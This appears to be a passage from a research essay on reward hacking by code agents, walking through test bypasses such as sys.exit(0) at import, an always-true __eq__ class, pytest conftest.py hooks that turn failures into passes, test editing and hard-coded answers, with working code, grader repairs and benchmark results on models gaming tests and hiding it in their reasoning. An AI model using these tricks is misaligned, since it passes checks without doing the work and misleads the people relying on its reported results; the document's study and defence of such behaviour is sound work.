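This is a second-hand reading, so the contrast between the two groups is more reliable than the exact values. Anthropic's text does confirm that awareness rose during training in the high-risk group, with nominal awareness rising more than exploitative awareness. The measurements come from a different version of the model, and the autoencoder's output is sometimes made up. Anthropic therefore checked that output against a simpler measure, which compares the activations with those produced by sentences about being graded. Transcripts already marked as aware scored higher on this measure. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that found grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. That figure isn't comparable with the 24%, which comes only from high-risk environments.

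Anthropic suppressed the activations corresponding to the awareness to see whether it affected behaviour. The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its good conduct, or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. The content of its solutions and how it implemented them stayed mostly the same, though Anthropic did not quantify this.

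The result is less relevant to test bypasses than it first appears, because Anthropic's risk label concerns graders that are language models. A model can score well with such a grader by predicting its judgement, without knowing what happens when Python loads a file or compares two objects. The result does show that training can teach a model to predict its grader, and that the model can act on this prediction without mentioning it in writing. A search for test-harness modelling that relied on the agent's written reasoning would probably miss much of it.

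In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents' main aim was to understand how their scorer worked.

### The dual-use argument

A dual-use skill is one that people can turn to both harmful and beneficial ends. The argument that test-harness modelling is such a skill, and that current training methods strengthen it, has four premises:

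1. Each test bypass depends on a fact about how the grader executes.
2. Execution-prediction training makes a model better at predicting such facts.
3. A model that predicts them better needs fewer tries to find a bypass.
4. Agents use bypasses more when bypasses are cheaper to find and verdicts earn reward.

If all four premises are true, teaching code agents to predict execution will lead them to bypass tests more often. The first three don't involve motive, so they apply equally when a developer asks a model to search a grader for bypasses in order to repair it. Only the fourth concerns what an agent does with a bypass once it can find one. If any premise is false, the training won't increase bypasses in the way the argument describes, although agents could still learn them in other ways, such as by rote.

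**Bypasses and execution.** The argument depends on the claim that finding a bypass takes a fact about execution that the agent couldn't easily do without. This is stronger than saying that every bypass depends on how the grader executes, which is trivially true because a verdict is the output of a program. The file that quits while loading fits the stronger claim well, since someone who had read only the two assertions would have no reason to think of it. Moving the first number to the end of the list does not fit, because anyone who can read the assertions can see that it satisfies them. Nor does the case in which o3 copied answers out of a grader file, since o3 only had to find the file. The stronger claim would be false if most of the bypasses that agents use in practice were of these simpler kinds. Researchers could check this by working out, for each of a set of confirmed bypasses,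 how little a person would need to know about the grader to construct it.

**From traces to graders.** A model that gets better at predicting function outputs may not get better at predicting graders. CWM's function traces, for example, leave out the file changes and exit status that several bypasses depend on. Practice at tracing may also add nothing if the model has already learned the relevant facts from Python documentation and forum posts, such as that a program that ends normally exits with status 0. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same amount of data, one with execution records and one with ordinary code. Both would then predict the verdicts of unfamiliar graders on a mixture of genuine solutions, ordinary failures and bypasses. If the two did equally well, even after small changes to the graders, the premise that training on execution records helps a model predict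 graders would be false.

**Fewer tries.** How much a good predictor saves depends on how rare bypasses are and how often the predictor raises a false alarm. Let *q* be the share of an agent's ideas that are bypasses, *t* the share of bypasses that it recognises, and *f* the share of other ideas that it mistakes for bypasses. If it submits only what it believes to be a bypass, the share of submissions that really are bypasses is

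q × t / (q × t + (1 − q) × f).

Suppose that one idea in a hundred is a bypass and that the agent recognises 80% of them. The last column uses groups of eight attempts, as in the earlier GRPO examples:

| Predictor | Submissions that are bypasses | Average tries to find one | Chance of at least one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 | 8% |
| False alarms on 10% of other ideas | 7.5% | 13 | 46% |
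| False alarms on 1% of other ideas | 45% | 2.2 | 99% |

An algorithm can't reinforce a bypass that never appears in the group, so even the mediocre predictor makes a large difference to training. The better predictor makes a bypass almost certain to appear.

These figures assume that the agent is looking for bypasses and that tries are slow or limited, and either assumption may be false. An agent that can run the visible tests in two seconds has little use for predicting the result, so the premise is most plausible for hidden tests, slow graders and tasks that allow only one submission. A predictor also only screens ideas that the agent still has to come up with. In the example, the agent would have to consider 125 ideas on average before it recognised a real bypass, compared with 100 if it tried everything. If thinking of an unusual submission is the difficult part, better prediction will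 save very little effort. The premise would be false if agents with accurate predictions of a grader's verdicts needed as many submissions to find a bypass as agents without them.

There is reason to expect agents trained with reinforcement learning to use bypasses that are easy to find, since a bypass that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct solution. But execution prediction may also make correct solutions easier to find. Suppose that before the extra training 10% of an agent's attempts are correct and 1% are bypasses, and that afterwards 30% are correct and 2% are bypasses. Bypasses have doubled as a share of all attempts but fallen from 9% to 6% of passes. The training has made the problem worse by the first measure and better by the second, so researchers testing this premise have to choose a measure in advance. I would want them to report both, because the share of attempts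 matters if each bypass does harm, while the share of passes helps show what kind of behaviour the training reinforces.

The premise would be false if agents found bypasses more easily but submitted them no more often. They might still solve the task instead, or the developer might detect and penalise bypasses so reliably that they no longer earned reward. OpenAI's study of o3 provides some evidence for this. As the model reasoned more and more about its graders during training, the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed stayed very low. This shows that a model can reason about its grader a great deal without exploiting it much. It is weaker evidence about what happens when bypasses are easy to find, because the model's beliefs about the graders may have been wrong, the graders may have been hard to fool, or OpenAI may have missed some of the hacks.

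The o3 results also make it harder to attribute bypasses to the skill of predicting graders. Højmark and colleagues found that the disposition to side with the grader grew during capabilities training, and practice on graded tasks could plausibly improve the skill over the same period. If bypasses then became more common, either change could be the cause. Separating the two requires tracking how accurately the model predicts its grader during training, as one experiment does, and improving the skill without changing the reward.

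## Early process exit and overridden equality methods

An agent can carry out both bypasses from inside `solution.py`. The submitted code interferes with the test run when the grader executes it, so the agent doesn't have to edit the tests or know the expected answers.

### Early process exit

The toy grader gives a reward of 1 only for exit status 0. According to *The Many Ways to Exit in Python* (2021), a Python program that crashes with an exception exits with code 1, so a submission that fails an assertion normally receives no reward.

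A program can also end itself, usually by calling `sys.exit()`, which raises `SystemExit`. According to Python's *Built-in Exceptions* page, if no code handles the exception, the interpreter exits without printing an error trace. A whole number passed to `sys.exit()` becomes the exit status, no value gives 0, and anything else, such as a string, gives 1.

The simplest form of the bypass is a `solution.py` with two lines:

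```python
import sys
sys.exit(0)
```

When the test file imports this submission, Python raises `SystemExit`. Nothing catches the exception, so the process ends with status 0 before reaching either assertion, and the runner assigns a reward of 1 although the submission doesn't define `sort_list`.

To predict this pass, an agent needs four facts:

- Python runs a file when it imports it.
- An unhandled `sys.exit(0)` gives status 0.
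- Nothing between the import and the end of the process catches the exception.
- The runner checks only the status.

The first two facts hold for any Python program, while the last two are about this grader. The third is easy to get wrong. If the designer wraps the import in a `try` block with `except Exception`, intending to fail any submission that breaks while loading, a submission that raises `SystemExit` would still pass. Python deliberately keeps `SystemExit` out of the `Exception` family so that this kind of handler doesn't catch it by accident.

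### The same line under pytest

Switching the runner to pytest requires a small change to its command and another to the test file. Pytest looks for test functions, and the toy file has none, so even the honest answer would exit with code 5, which means no tests were found. Suppose the designer moves both assertions into a function called `test_sort_list` and leaves the import at the top.

Pytest first loads the test files to find the tests, a stage it calls collection, and then runs each test, so the two-line submission exits during collection. Current versions of pytest let a `SystemExit` at this stage escape to the outermost loop, where pytest records an internal error and sets the exit status to 3. Version 8.2.0 treated the exit as an ordinary loading error in one file, loaded the other files, and then stopped with status 2. *Consider KeyboardInterrupt/SystemExit at collection time* (Hammer,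 2024) changed this, and pytest's *Releases* (2024) lists the fix under version 8.2.1.

The result differs again if `sys.exit(0)` is inside `sort_list`, because pytest is then running a test. Pytest runs each test inside code that catches every exception and, by default, re-raises only a keyboard interrupt and pytest's own exit signal. It marks the test as failed for any other exception that isn't a request to skip. This is clearly intentional, because an older copy of pytest's own tests, kept in the test runner of Cobalt, a Google software project, includes one that raises `SystemExit(42)` inside a test and requires pytest to report a failure.

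| Position of `sys.exit(0)` | Plain Python | pytest 8.2.0 | pytest 8.2.1 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of `solution.py` | status 0, reward 1 | status 2, reward 0 | status 3, reward 0 |
| Inside `sort_list` | status 0, reward 1 | status 1, reward 0 | status 1, reward 0 |

An agent that has only learned that exiting with 0 passes the tests would be right about the first column and wrong about the other two. An agent that models the harness doesn't have to predict the exact exit status, because 1, 2 and 3 all receive no reward. Predicting the verdict is therefore easier here than predicting the terminal output.

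Pytest still isn't a secure grader, because the submission shares a process with the code that records the results.

### Counting the tests

To prevent bypasses by early exit, the runner should require a report that the expected number of tests ran and passed. The toy grader has two assertions, so the runner should give a reward only when it receives two passes, and a process that quits during the import produces none.

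Pytest's exit codes detect only some missing tests. Pytest returns code 5 when it finds no tests, but a run that finds one test out of two can still return 0. The pytest documentation also directs users who want a different code for an empty run to a plugin, and a project that uses it to turn code 5 into 0 can no longer detect an empty run from the exit code. The designer therefore has to set the expected number of tests in advance and compare it with the number in the report.

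Some test suites skip tests on certain operating systems, so a test count taken on one machine can cause correct programs to fail on another. It is safer to get the count by running the reference solution in the same environment as the submissions. The test report also has to reach the runner by a route that the submission can't write to, or the submission could forge the report just as it could fake an exit status.

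### Overridden equality

A Python class sets its own rule for `==` through a method called `__eq__`. Programmers have good reasons to use it. Two objects that represent the same date, for example, should count as equal even if they are separate objects in memory. But a submission can use the same method to return an object that claims to equal anything:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
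        return True

def sort_list(xs):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

Both assertions run and hold, and the runner pays reward 1, because `==` isn't comparing two ordinary lists as the designer assumed.

An obvious response is to put the expected answer on the left, so that the list's own rule applies first. To see why this fails, it helps to go through how Python evaluates `a == b`:

1. Python normally calls the `__eq__` method of `a`, the left operand. The exception is when the type of `b` is a subclass of the type of `a`, meaning a specialised version of it, and supplies its own method. Python then calls the method of `b` first.
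2. If that method returns the special value `NotImplemented`, Python calls the other operand's method.
3. If both return `NotImplemented`, Python checks whether `a` and `b` are the same object in memory.

The submission's equality method can decide the result in either order. In the original assertion, the `AlwaysEqual` object is on the left, so Python calls its method first, gets `True`, and never calls the list's method. If the designer swaps the sides, Python calls the list's method first, but that method returns `NotImplemented`, not `False`, for anything that isn't a list. Python then calls the `AlwaysEqual` object's method, which returns `True`. If the submission used a subclass of `list` with its own equality method, Python would call that method first from either side.

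This behaviour is useful in ordinary programs because it lets a new type define how it compares with existing types. But it means the designer can trust the result of `==` only if they trust both operands.

What an agent must predict here is how the test handles the returned object before and during the comparison. Small differences in the test line matter a great deal:

| Condition in the assertion | What happens with `AlwaysEqual` | Outcome |
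|---|---|---|
| `sort_list([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]` | Its method returns `True` | holds |
| `[1, 2, 3] == sort_list([3, 1, 2])` | The list's method gives way to it | holds |
| `sort_list([3, 1, 2])[0] == 1` | The object has no items to look up, so Python raises an error | fails |
| `str(sort_list([3, 1, 2])) == "[1, 2, 3]"` | Python compares two ordinary strings, which differ | fails |

The choice of runner makes no difference. The test function finishes without an exception, so pytest records a pass and exits with status 0. Counting the tests doesn't help either, because both assertions ran.

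Training on execution traces should prepare a model better for overriding equality methods than for early exit. When a test compares objects whose `__eq__` method is written in Python, a line-by-line tracer can record the call to that method and its return value. CWM's traces of real unit tests probably contain many such comparisons, nearly all of them legitimate. But its function traces omit the exit status, which early exit depends on.

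### A repair that covers both

The fix for overridden equality is to check types and compare plain data in a process that the submission can't alter. A type check alone is a partial fix. It has to require an exact type, because a subclass of `list` can define its own equality method, and it has to cover the items inside the list, because Python compares lists item by item. If the check runs in the same process as the submission, it is also reliable only if the submission hasn't altered anything else there.

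Moving the comparison out of that process removes most of these worries. A short file, `call.py`, loads the submission, runs it on one input and prints the answer as JSON, a text format for simple data such as numbers, strings and lists:

```python
import json, sys
from solution import sort_list

print(json.dumps(sort_list(json.loads(sys.argv[1]))))
```

The runner keeps the expected answers to itself and does the comparing and counting:

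```python
import json, subprocess, sys

cases = [([3, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3]), ([5, 4], [4, 5])]
passed = 0
for xs, expected in cases:
    run = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "call.py", json.dumps(xs)],
                         capture_output=True, text=True)
    try:
        answer = json.loads(run.stdout)
    except ValueError:
        continue
    if (type(answer) is list and all(type(n) is int for n in answer)
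            and answer == expected):
        passed += 1
reward = 1 if passed == len(cases) else 0
```

If the submission exits while loading, it prints nothing, `json.loads` raises an error on the empty text, and the case doesn't count as a pass. If the submission returns an `AlwaysEqual` object, `call.py` can't convert it to JSON, so it crashes and again prints nothing. The runner reads text and builds its own list from it, so it never handles an object that the submission made. The submission can print any text, but it passes only if the answer is right. Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator works on similar principles.

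The design also requires the submission to run without access to the runner's files, for example in its own container, because it could otherwise read or change the expected answers. Even with that separation, the function that fills in whole numbers still passes both cases.

The repair also changes the verdict on some legitimate programs. JSON has no tuples, so an answer of `(1, 2, 3)` arrives as `[1, 2, 3]` and now passes, though it would have failed the original assertion. A correct function that prints a debugging message now fails, because the message makes the output invalid JSON. Designers who harden a grader this way should rerun it on known correct solutions, since the change may replace wrong passes with wrong failures, which also harm training.

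### How much an agent has to predict

The stronger form of the dual-use argument's first premise is that an agent couldn't easily find a bypass without predicting execution. This looks doubtful for early exit and overridden equality methods, because people have written both tricks down. Programming tutorials explain how to stop a program with `sys.exit(0)`. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 types of reward hack in code and notes that earlier researchers had studied operator overloading, which means redefining operators such as `==`.

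Deshpande and colleagues gave their list to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to write realistic records of agents at work, some with reward hacks and some without. Three software engineers reviewed the records and accepted about 81% of them. This shows that the model could describe reward hacks convincingly, but because it also simulated the tool outputs, the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the hacks would have worked on a real grader.

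*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, provides more direct evidence. They reproduced an Anthropic study that trained models in environments open to both bypasses, using graders that also accepted a third, patching the test configuration. They trained four open models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the three bypasses, then used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with no mention of bypasses in the prompt. The two Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) reliably learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but the two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) did not.

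The Olmo result suggests that a model can turn a written description into a working bypass without special training in execution prediction. The GPT-OSS result is harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents implanted knowledge of the bypasses, and that all four models learned to hack in most runs where the prompt described the bypasses and asked the models not to use them. So the GPT-OSS models could evidently carry out at least one of the three. They seem to have lacked either a reason to try it or enough attempts in which they happened to try it. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration in the runs that relied on documents, partly by increasing the number of attempts in each problem's group.

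In some runs, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model led to agents that hacked while their written reasoning described trying to solve the problem. Golechha and colleagues suspect that these agents had memorized the bypass. If so, the agents weren't working out how the grader executes, at least not in writing.

The main hacking rates in these experiments pool all three bypasses, so they don't show whether models found early exit easier than overridden equality. Every setting also described the bypasses to the models in some form, so the experiments didn't measure how often the same models would have discovered them unaided.

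Recall also reduces the number of submissions that prediction can save. Suppose an agent knows five tricks and exactly one works on the current grader. Trying them in random order takes three submissions on average, and a perfect predictor reduces that to one. The saving is much smaller than in the earlier example, where an agent without a predictor needed 100 tries. If each of eight attempts in a training group uses one of the five tricks at random, there is already an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Prediction matters more when the agent has a single submission, because a perfect predictor raises the chance of success from 20% to 100%.

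For these two bypasses, I think prediction is mainly useful for choosing among known tricks. Prediction matters more for early exit, because the same line passes under plain Python and fails under pytest. Overridden equality works with either runner on any test that compares the returned object directly. Many tests do this, so an agent can override equality out of habit and often succeed.

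## Patched test configuration, edited tests and special-cased outputs

The remaining three kinds of test bypass exploit the files a grader loads or the inputs it tests. An agent can patch the test runner's configuration, edit the tests, or store the expected answers in its program.

### Patched configuration

Pytest automatically loads any `conftest.py` in the test folders, without any test importing it. Meta's team used this file for its tracer, and projects usually use it for tasks such as preparing shared test data. A `conftest.py` can also define hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at set points in a run. One hook handles each test's result before pytest records it, and can change a failure to a pass.

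Suppose the toy grader runs pytest and the agent submits a `sort_list` that returns its input unchanged. Normally the first assertion fails and pytest exits with status 1. If the agent adds a `conftest.py` with a hook of this kind, the assertion still fails, but pytest records a pass and exits with status 0. The bypass acts at step 4, the record of the outcome. Counting the tests doesn't expose it, because the report contains the right number of passes. Hidden tests don't expose it either, since the hook changes every result regardless of what the test checks.

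Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe this weakness in SWE-bench. SWE-bench applies the agent's patch in a container and runs the tests in that same container. Before the run, it restores the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue, but it leaves any other file as the agent left it. Applied to the toy task, the rule works like this:

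| File when the agent stops | On the list to restore? | File at grading |
|---|---|---|
| `test_solution.py`, edited | yes | the designer's version |
| `solution.py`, edited | no | the agent's version |
| `conftest.py`, new | no | the agent's version, which pytest loads |

Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line `conftest.py` that passes almost every SWE-bench task without solving any. This shows that the benchmark could be exploited, but it isn't evidence of how agents behave when nobody asks them to attack it. A simpler loophole prompted their example. A model called IQuest-Coder-V1 had obtained about a quarter of its correct answers by reading the real fixes in the project's commit history.

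Predicting that a patched configuration will pass requires knowing that the grader runs pytest, that new files stay in place until grading, and that the grader takes its result from pytest's report. Whether new files stay in place is hard to learn from execution data, because function traces don't record which files a grader restores. The agent's terminal doesn't show this either, because the grader restores files after the agent stops.

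Whether a bypass works also depends on the runner. The original toy grader runs the test file as plain Python, which doesn't load `conftest.py`, so this bypass fails. Early exit does the opposite, passing under plain Python and failing under pytest. An agent that knew both tricks but had only one submission would need to know the runner to choose between them.

The fix is to grade in a clean copy of the project and accept only the intended source changes. In the toy task, the runner would create a new folder, add its own `test_solution.py`, and copy in only `solution.py` from the submission. This is safer than just deleting `conftest.py`, because pytest also reads settings from files such as `pytest.ini` and `pyproject.toml`. The submission should still run in a separate process from the code that records results.

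The rule is harder to write for real projects, because a correct fix may need a new source file or a change to the project's configuration. A grader that accepts changes only to the files the reference fix touched will reject correct fixes made elsewhere. Accepting all changes in the source folders and none in the test folders is usually better, but the designer still has to check the rule against known correct fixes.

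Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, repaired tasks in which agents had obtained information they weren't supposed to have. In three case studies, they found that a patch could block the recorded exploit but leave the same information available by another route. They therefore replayed the old exploit against each patch, then had agents attempt the task again and audited the new passes. No attempt against the final patches reached the protected information, and all the passes were legitimate. The same procedure would suit bypasses in which an agent changes the test configuration, because a fresh agent may try a file that the designer didn't think of.

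### Edited and deleted tests

An agent that can write to the test file can remove the check. In the toy task, it could replace both assertions with `print("ok")`, and the process would then end normally with status 0 for any `solution.py`. All seven steps assume that the test file is still the one the designer wrote, which would no longer be true. The agent only has to predict that the grader will run the edited copy. That prediction would be wrong for the test files that SWE-bench restores.

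Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied how this behaviour develops during training. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt contained the problem and the function's signature, but not the tests. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In one setting, the models could overwrite the `run_tests()` function, although the prompt never suggested it.

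Many attempts rewrote `run_tests()` from the first training step. Most failed because the models wrote assertions that their own programs couldn't satisfy. After about ten steps, the models went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they resumed rewriting the tests but replaced the assertions with print statements, which can't fail. Wu and Tang saw this pattern in both models across five random seeds.

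They then tested the trained models on new problems, measuring hacking with write access to the tests and solving without it:

| Model | Write access in training? | Hack rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | no | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The models that learned to rewrite tests became much worse at programming than those that trained without write access. In the same setting, two Qwen3 models that their developers had already trained with reinforcement learning reached hack rates of 79.0% and 75.2%.

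The early failures look like failures of prediction, since a model that could trace its own program through its new assertions would have seen that they would fail. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest attempts improved the models' understanding of what passes. But trial and error could also explain the change. If one of the 16 attempts in a group replaces the assertions with a print statement and the other 15 compile but fail, the rewrite gets a reward of 3.5 and the others get 0.5 each. GRPO then gives the rewrite a score of about +3.9. A few chance successes like this would be enough to make the trick more common, even if the model couldn't explain why it worked.

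The supply of honest rewards strongly affected whether the models went back to hacking. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding solutions and never returned to rewriting tests, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was tighter.

Wu and Tang also looked for signs of three concepts in the models' activations: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of evaluation. The shortcut signal tracked hacking closely. The evaluation-awareness signal rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama-3.2-3B. This is weak evidence that the models weren't thinking much about the grader, because the sentences used to define awareness were about being observed or judged. A model could work out what `run_tests()` will return without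 representing that it is being observed or judged.

Wu and Tang acknowledge that the setting is deliberately artificial. Their remedy, which lowers the reward for attempts with a strong shortcut signal, cut the hack rates to 24.9% and 15.1%, but they note that restricting write access to the tests is generally simpler.

#### Test maintenance and tampering

Agents sometimes have good reason to edit tests. Suppose a developer asks for `sort_list` to return numbers in descending order. The assertion that `sort_list([5, 4])` equals `[4, 5]` now contradicts the task, so the agent should change the expected answer to `[5, 4]`. The same edit is tampering if the task is still to sort in ascending order and the function returns its input unchanged. A reviewer has to compare the edit with the task to tell the two cases apart.

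A detector that flags every change to a test file will therefore raise false alarms. Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, deleted the test file on 3.4% of their 145 unambiguous problems, but only after its program had passed. They think it had learned in training to clean up after itself. Gemini also rewrote the test script once to remove the time limit. They counted this as reward hacking, even though Gemini's program was correct under the original script.

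The designer can fix this by running their tests in the clean copy, whatever the agent has changed in its own. If the task changes what the program should do, the designer has to supply updated tests, and a reviewer can look at the agent's versions separately. This lets the agent maintain tests without setting its own reward.

### Special-cased outputs

A special-cased program returns stored answers for the inputs that the grader tests. On the toy task, it could be as simple as this:

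```python
def sort_list(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    return [4, 5]
```

Both assertions pass because the function returns ordinary lists with the right numbers. The failure is at step 7, where the designer assumes that two short lists represent every list.

An agent can write this program by copying the inputs and answers from `test_solution.py`, without knowing about exit codes, imports or equality methods. The program passes under plain Python, under pytest and in the grader that compares JSON in a separate process. Its only assumption about execution is that the test calls the function and checks the answer, which an honest solution assumes too. Better prediction of the harness would hardly help an agent find this bypass, so special-casing is the hardest case for the dual-use argument's first premise.

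Some kinds of special-casing require the agent to know more about the grading. A program can look up the answer in the test-case file when it runs, but this works only if the file is still there at grading and contains the cases in use. In Gabor and colleagues' benchmark, such a program passes the visible cases but fails the held-out ones, which the researchers keep in another file. If the agent can't see the tests, it has to guess the inputs. To do that, it needs to know what designers tend to test, which it doesn't learn directly from execution traces.

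The fix is to test on hidden inputs that are randomly generated for each grading round. Suppose the grader draws lists of three whole numbers from 0 to 9, of which there are 1,000. The special-cased function is right on only one of them, `[3, 1, 2]`. The function that fills in whole numbers is right when the three numbers are consecutive, in any order, which is true of 48 lists. It therefore has a 4.8% chance of passing one random case and a 0.2% chance of passing two.

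Programs that are right on most inputs are harder to catch. If a program gives the right answer on 90% of random inputs, it passes ten independent cases 35% of the time and fifty cases about 0.5% of the time. Gabor and colleagues call such programs heuristic solutions. Some solve small inputs by exhaustive search and return a fixed value, such as 0, for all large ones. Random testing should therefore deliberately include inputs on which common shortcuts fail, such as large inputs, repeated numbers and empty lists.

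Tests with random inputs also need a way to check the answers. The designer can run a trusted solution on each input, or check that the answer has the right properties. A property check can be too weak, however. Gabor and colleagues describe an early case in which GenProg, a program that repaired code by simulated evolution, had to sort a list. It returned an empty list because the checker tested only whether the output was in order. A sound check would also test that the output contained the same numbers as the input. During training, attempts at the same problem should share the same random inputs, since an unlucky draw could otherwise give the better of two programs the lower reward.

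### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit tests, using tasks whose tests cannot be passed honestly. A language model altered tests from two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. In the one-off version, it changed one expected answer, for example by requiring 3 where the task implies 2. In the conflicting version, it added an assertion that contradicts an existing one. Each version has 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench and 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that the original fix or an empty patch could pass.

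The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to modify it. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. On the SWE-bench tasks, three of them passed this often:

| Model | One-off | Conflicting | Conflicting, with a way to ask for human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% | a much smaller effect |
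| o3 | 39% | 49% | 12% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70% of the one-off tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. Rates on the programming problems were much lower: GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off version. On the conflicting version of those problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. Because the prompt changes these rates without changing the model's skill, they can't measure a fixed property of the model and are little evidence of its skill.

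Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, but some of these passes aren't test bypasses in the sense used here. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, then found that an altered test required one class to be a different object from itself. The agent reversed the assertion and said so in its final summary. This disobeyed an explicit instruction, but the bug fix was correct. Gabor and colleagues consider such corrections arguably desirable. In *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also warn that inconsistent tests can prompt repairs that agents openly disclose.

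The objection applies mainly to the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, which edited the tests in more than 79% of the conflicting tasks they passed. It doesn't apply to agents that left the tests alone, because only an incorrect program can pass an unedited test that contradicts the task.

OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 and o3 each used four methods in more than 14% of their passes: editing tests, overriding comparisons, special-casing, and recording state so that the same call gives different results at different times. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased. The difference is probably because a stored answer can satisfy a single wrong expected value, but not two assertions that require different results from the same call.

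One of o3's solutions shows how much prediction the elaborate methods can require. A test in Django, a web framework, asserted that two objects were unequal, then that one was less than the other, and then that they were equal. The agent noticed that the less-than check came between the contradictory assertions. It changed the less-than method to set a flag on both objects and the equality method to behave differently once the flag was set. This is a strong form of test-harness modelling, because the trick works only if the assertions run in that order. However, o3 could read the test and run it repeatedly, so the example doesn't show that it could have predicted the verdict without running the test.

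Claude Sonnet 3.7 needed two attempts at a similar trick. A test called the same function twice with identical inputs and required different results. The agent first stored the second answer and returned it for both calls, which broke the first assertion. It added a counter to tell the calls apart only after seeing that failure. A better prediction would have saved one test run, which takes little effort when the tests are visible.

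Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding them brought the pass rate close to zero, but it made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and prevented edits, but agents could still special-case outputs or override comparisons.

### Hidden tests, judges and edit detection

*ImpossibleBench* can't show how often agents exploit tests when an honest solution exists. Most problems in Gabor and colleagues' *EvilGenie* do have one, and the agents exploited them far less. On the 145 unambiguous problems, these were the rates for three commercial agents running 2025 models:

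| Agent | Hard-coded answers | Heuristic solution | Changed the test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0% | 0.7%, plus 3.4% deletions |

Most of Claude's heuristic solutions failed the visible tests, as did two of its three attempts to hard-code answers, so those failed attempts weren't test bypasses. On the nine ambiguous problems, Gemini hard-coded answers 22.2% of the time, less often than Codex or Claude Code.

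Gabor and colleagues compared three ways to detect the behaviour. Across all 154 problems and three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human review found that seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest programs. The held-out tests missed Claude Code's three successful shortcuts and three of the hard-coded programs on the ambiguous problems.

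Language-model judges did better. On the submissions from Codex and Claude Code to the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case and wrongly flagged one honest program. On the ambiguous problems, where it is often debatable what counts as a hack, it missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two honest programs. Edit detection contributed very little, since the only changes it found were Gemini's, and the programs submitted with them were correct.

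The judges' success may not carry over to larger projects. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models detected 86–89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a judge accepted an agent's explanation that it was preserving compatibility with older code, although the change contradicted the task. Preventing these bypasses with clean copies and new inputs is safer than relying on a judge to detect them afterwards.

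The same models also special-case at different rates on the two benchmarks. Gabor and colleagues compare their ambiguous problems with *ImpossibleBench*'s LiveCodeBench tasks, on which GPT-5 exploited the tests about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. They suggest that models are more likely to hard-code the answer a grader expects when that answer is valid than when it is wrong.

### Results on newer models

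A May 2026 revision of *EvilGenie* added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend in hacking over time across all developers, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models solve more of these problems legitimately, so the hacking may only have moved to harder tasks.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacks. Its hack rate on *ImpossibleBench*'s LiveCodeBench tasks, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 3% to 38%, but its rate on the SWE-bench tasks rose only slightly. Versions of the model that had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to hack. The increase on LiveCodeBench came from a change in reward, with no additional training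 in execution prediction.

Audits of the newest models find high rates of a different exploit. Luo and colleagues examined passing runs on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of repository tasks. They counted a task as a violation if an agent had deliberately exploited the evaluation in any passing attempt:

| Model | Violations among passed tasks compared |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% of 49 |
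| Claude Fable 5 | 73% of 49 |
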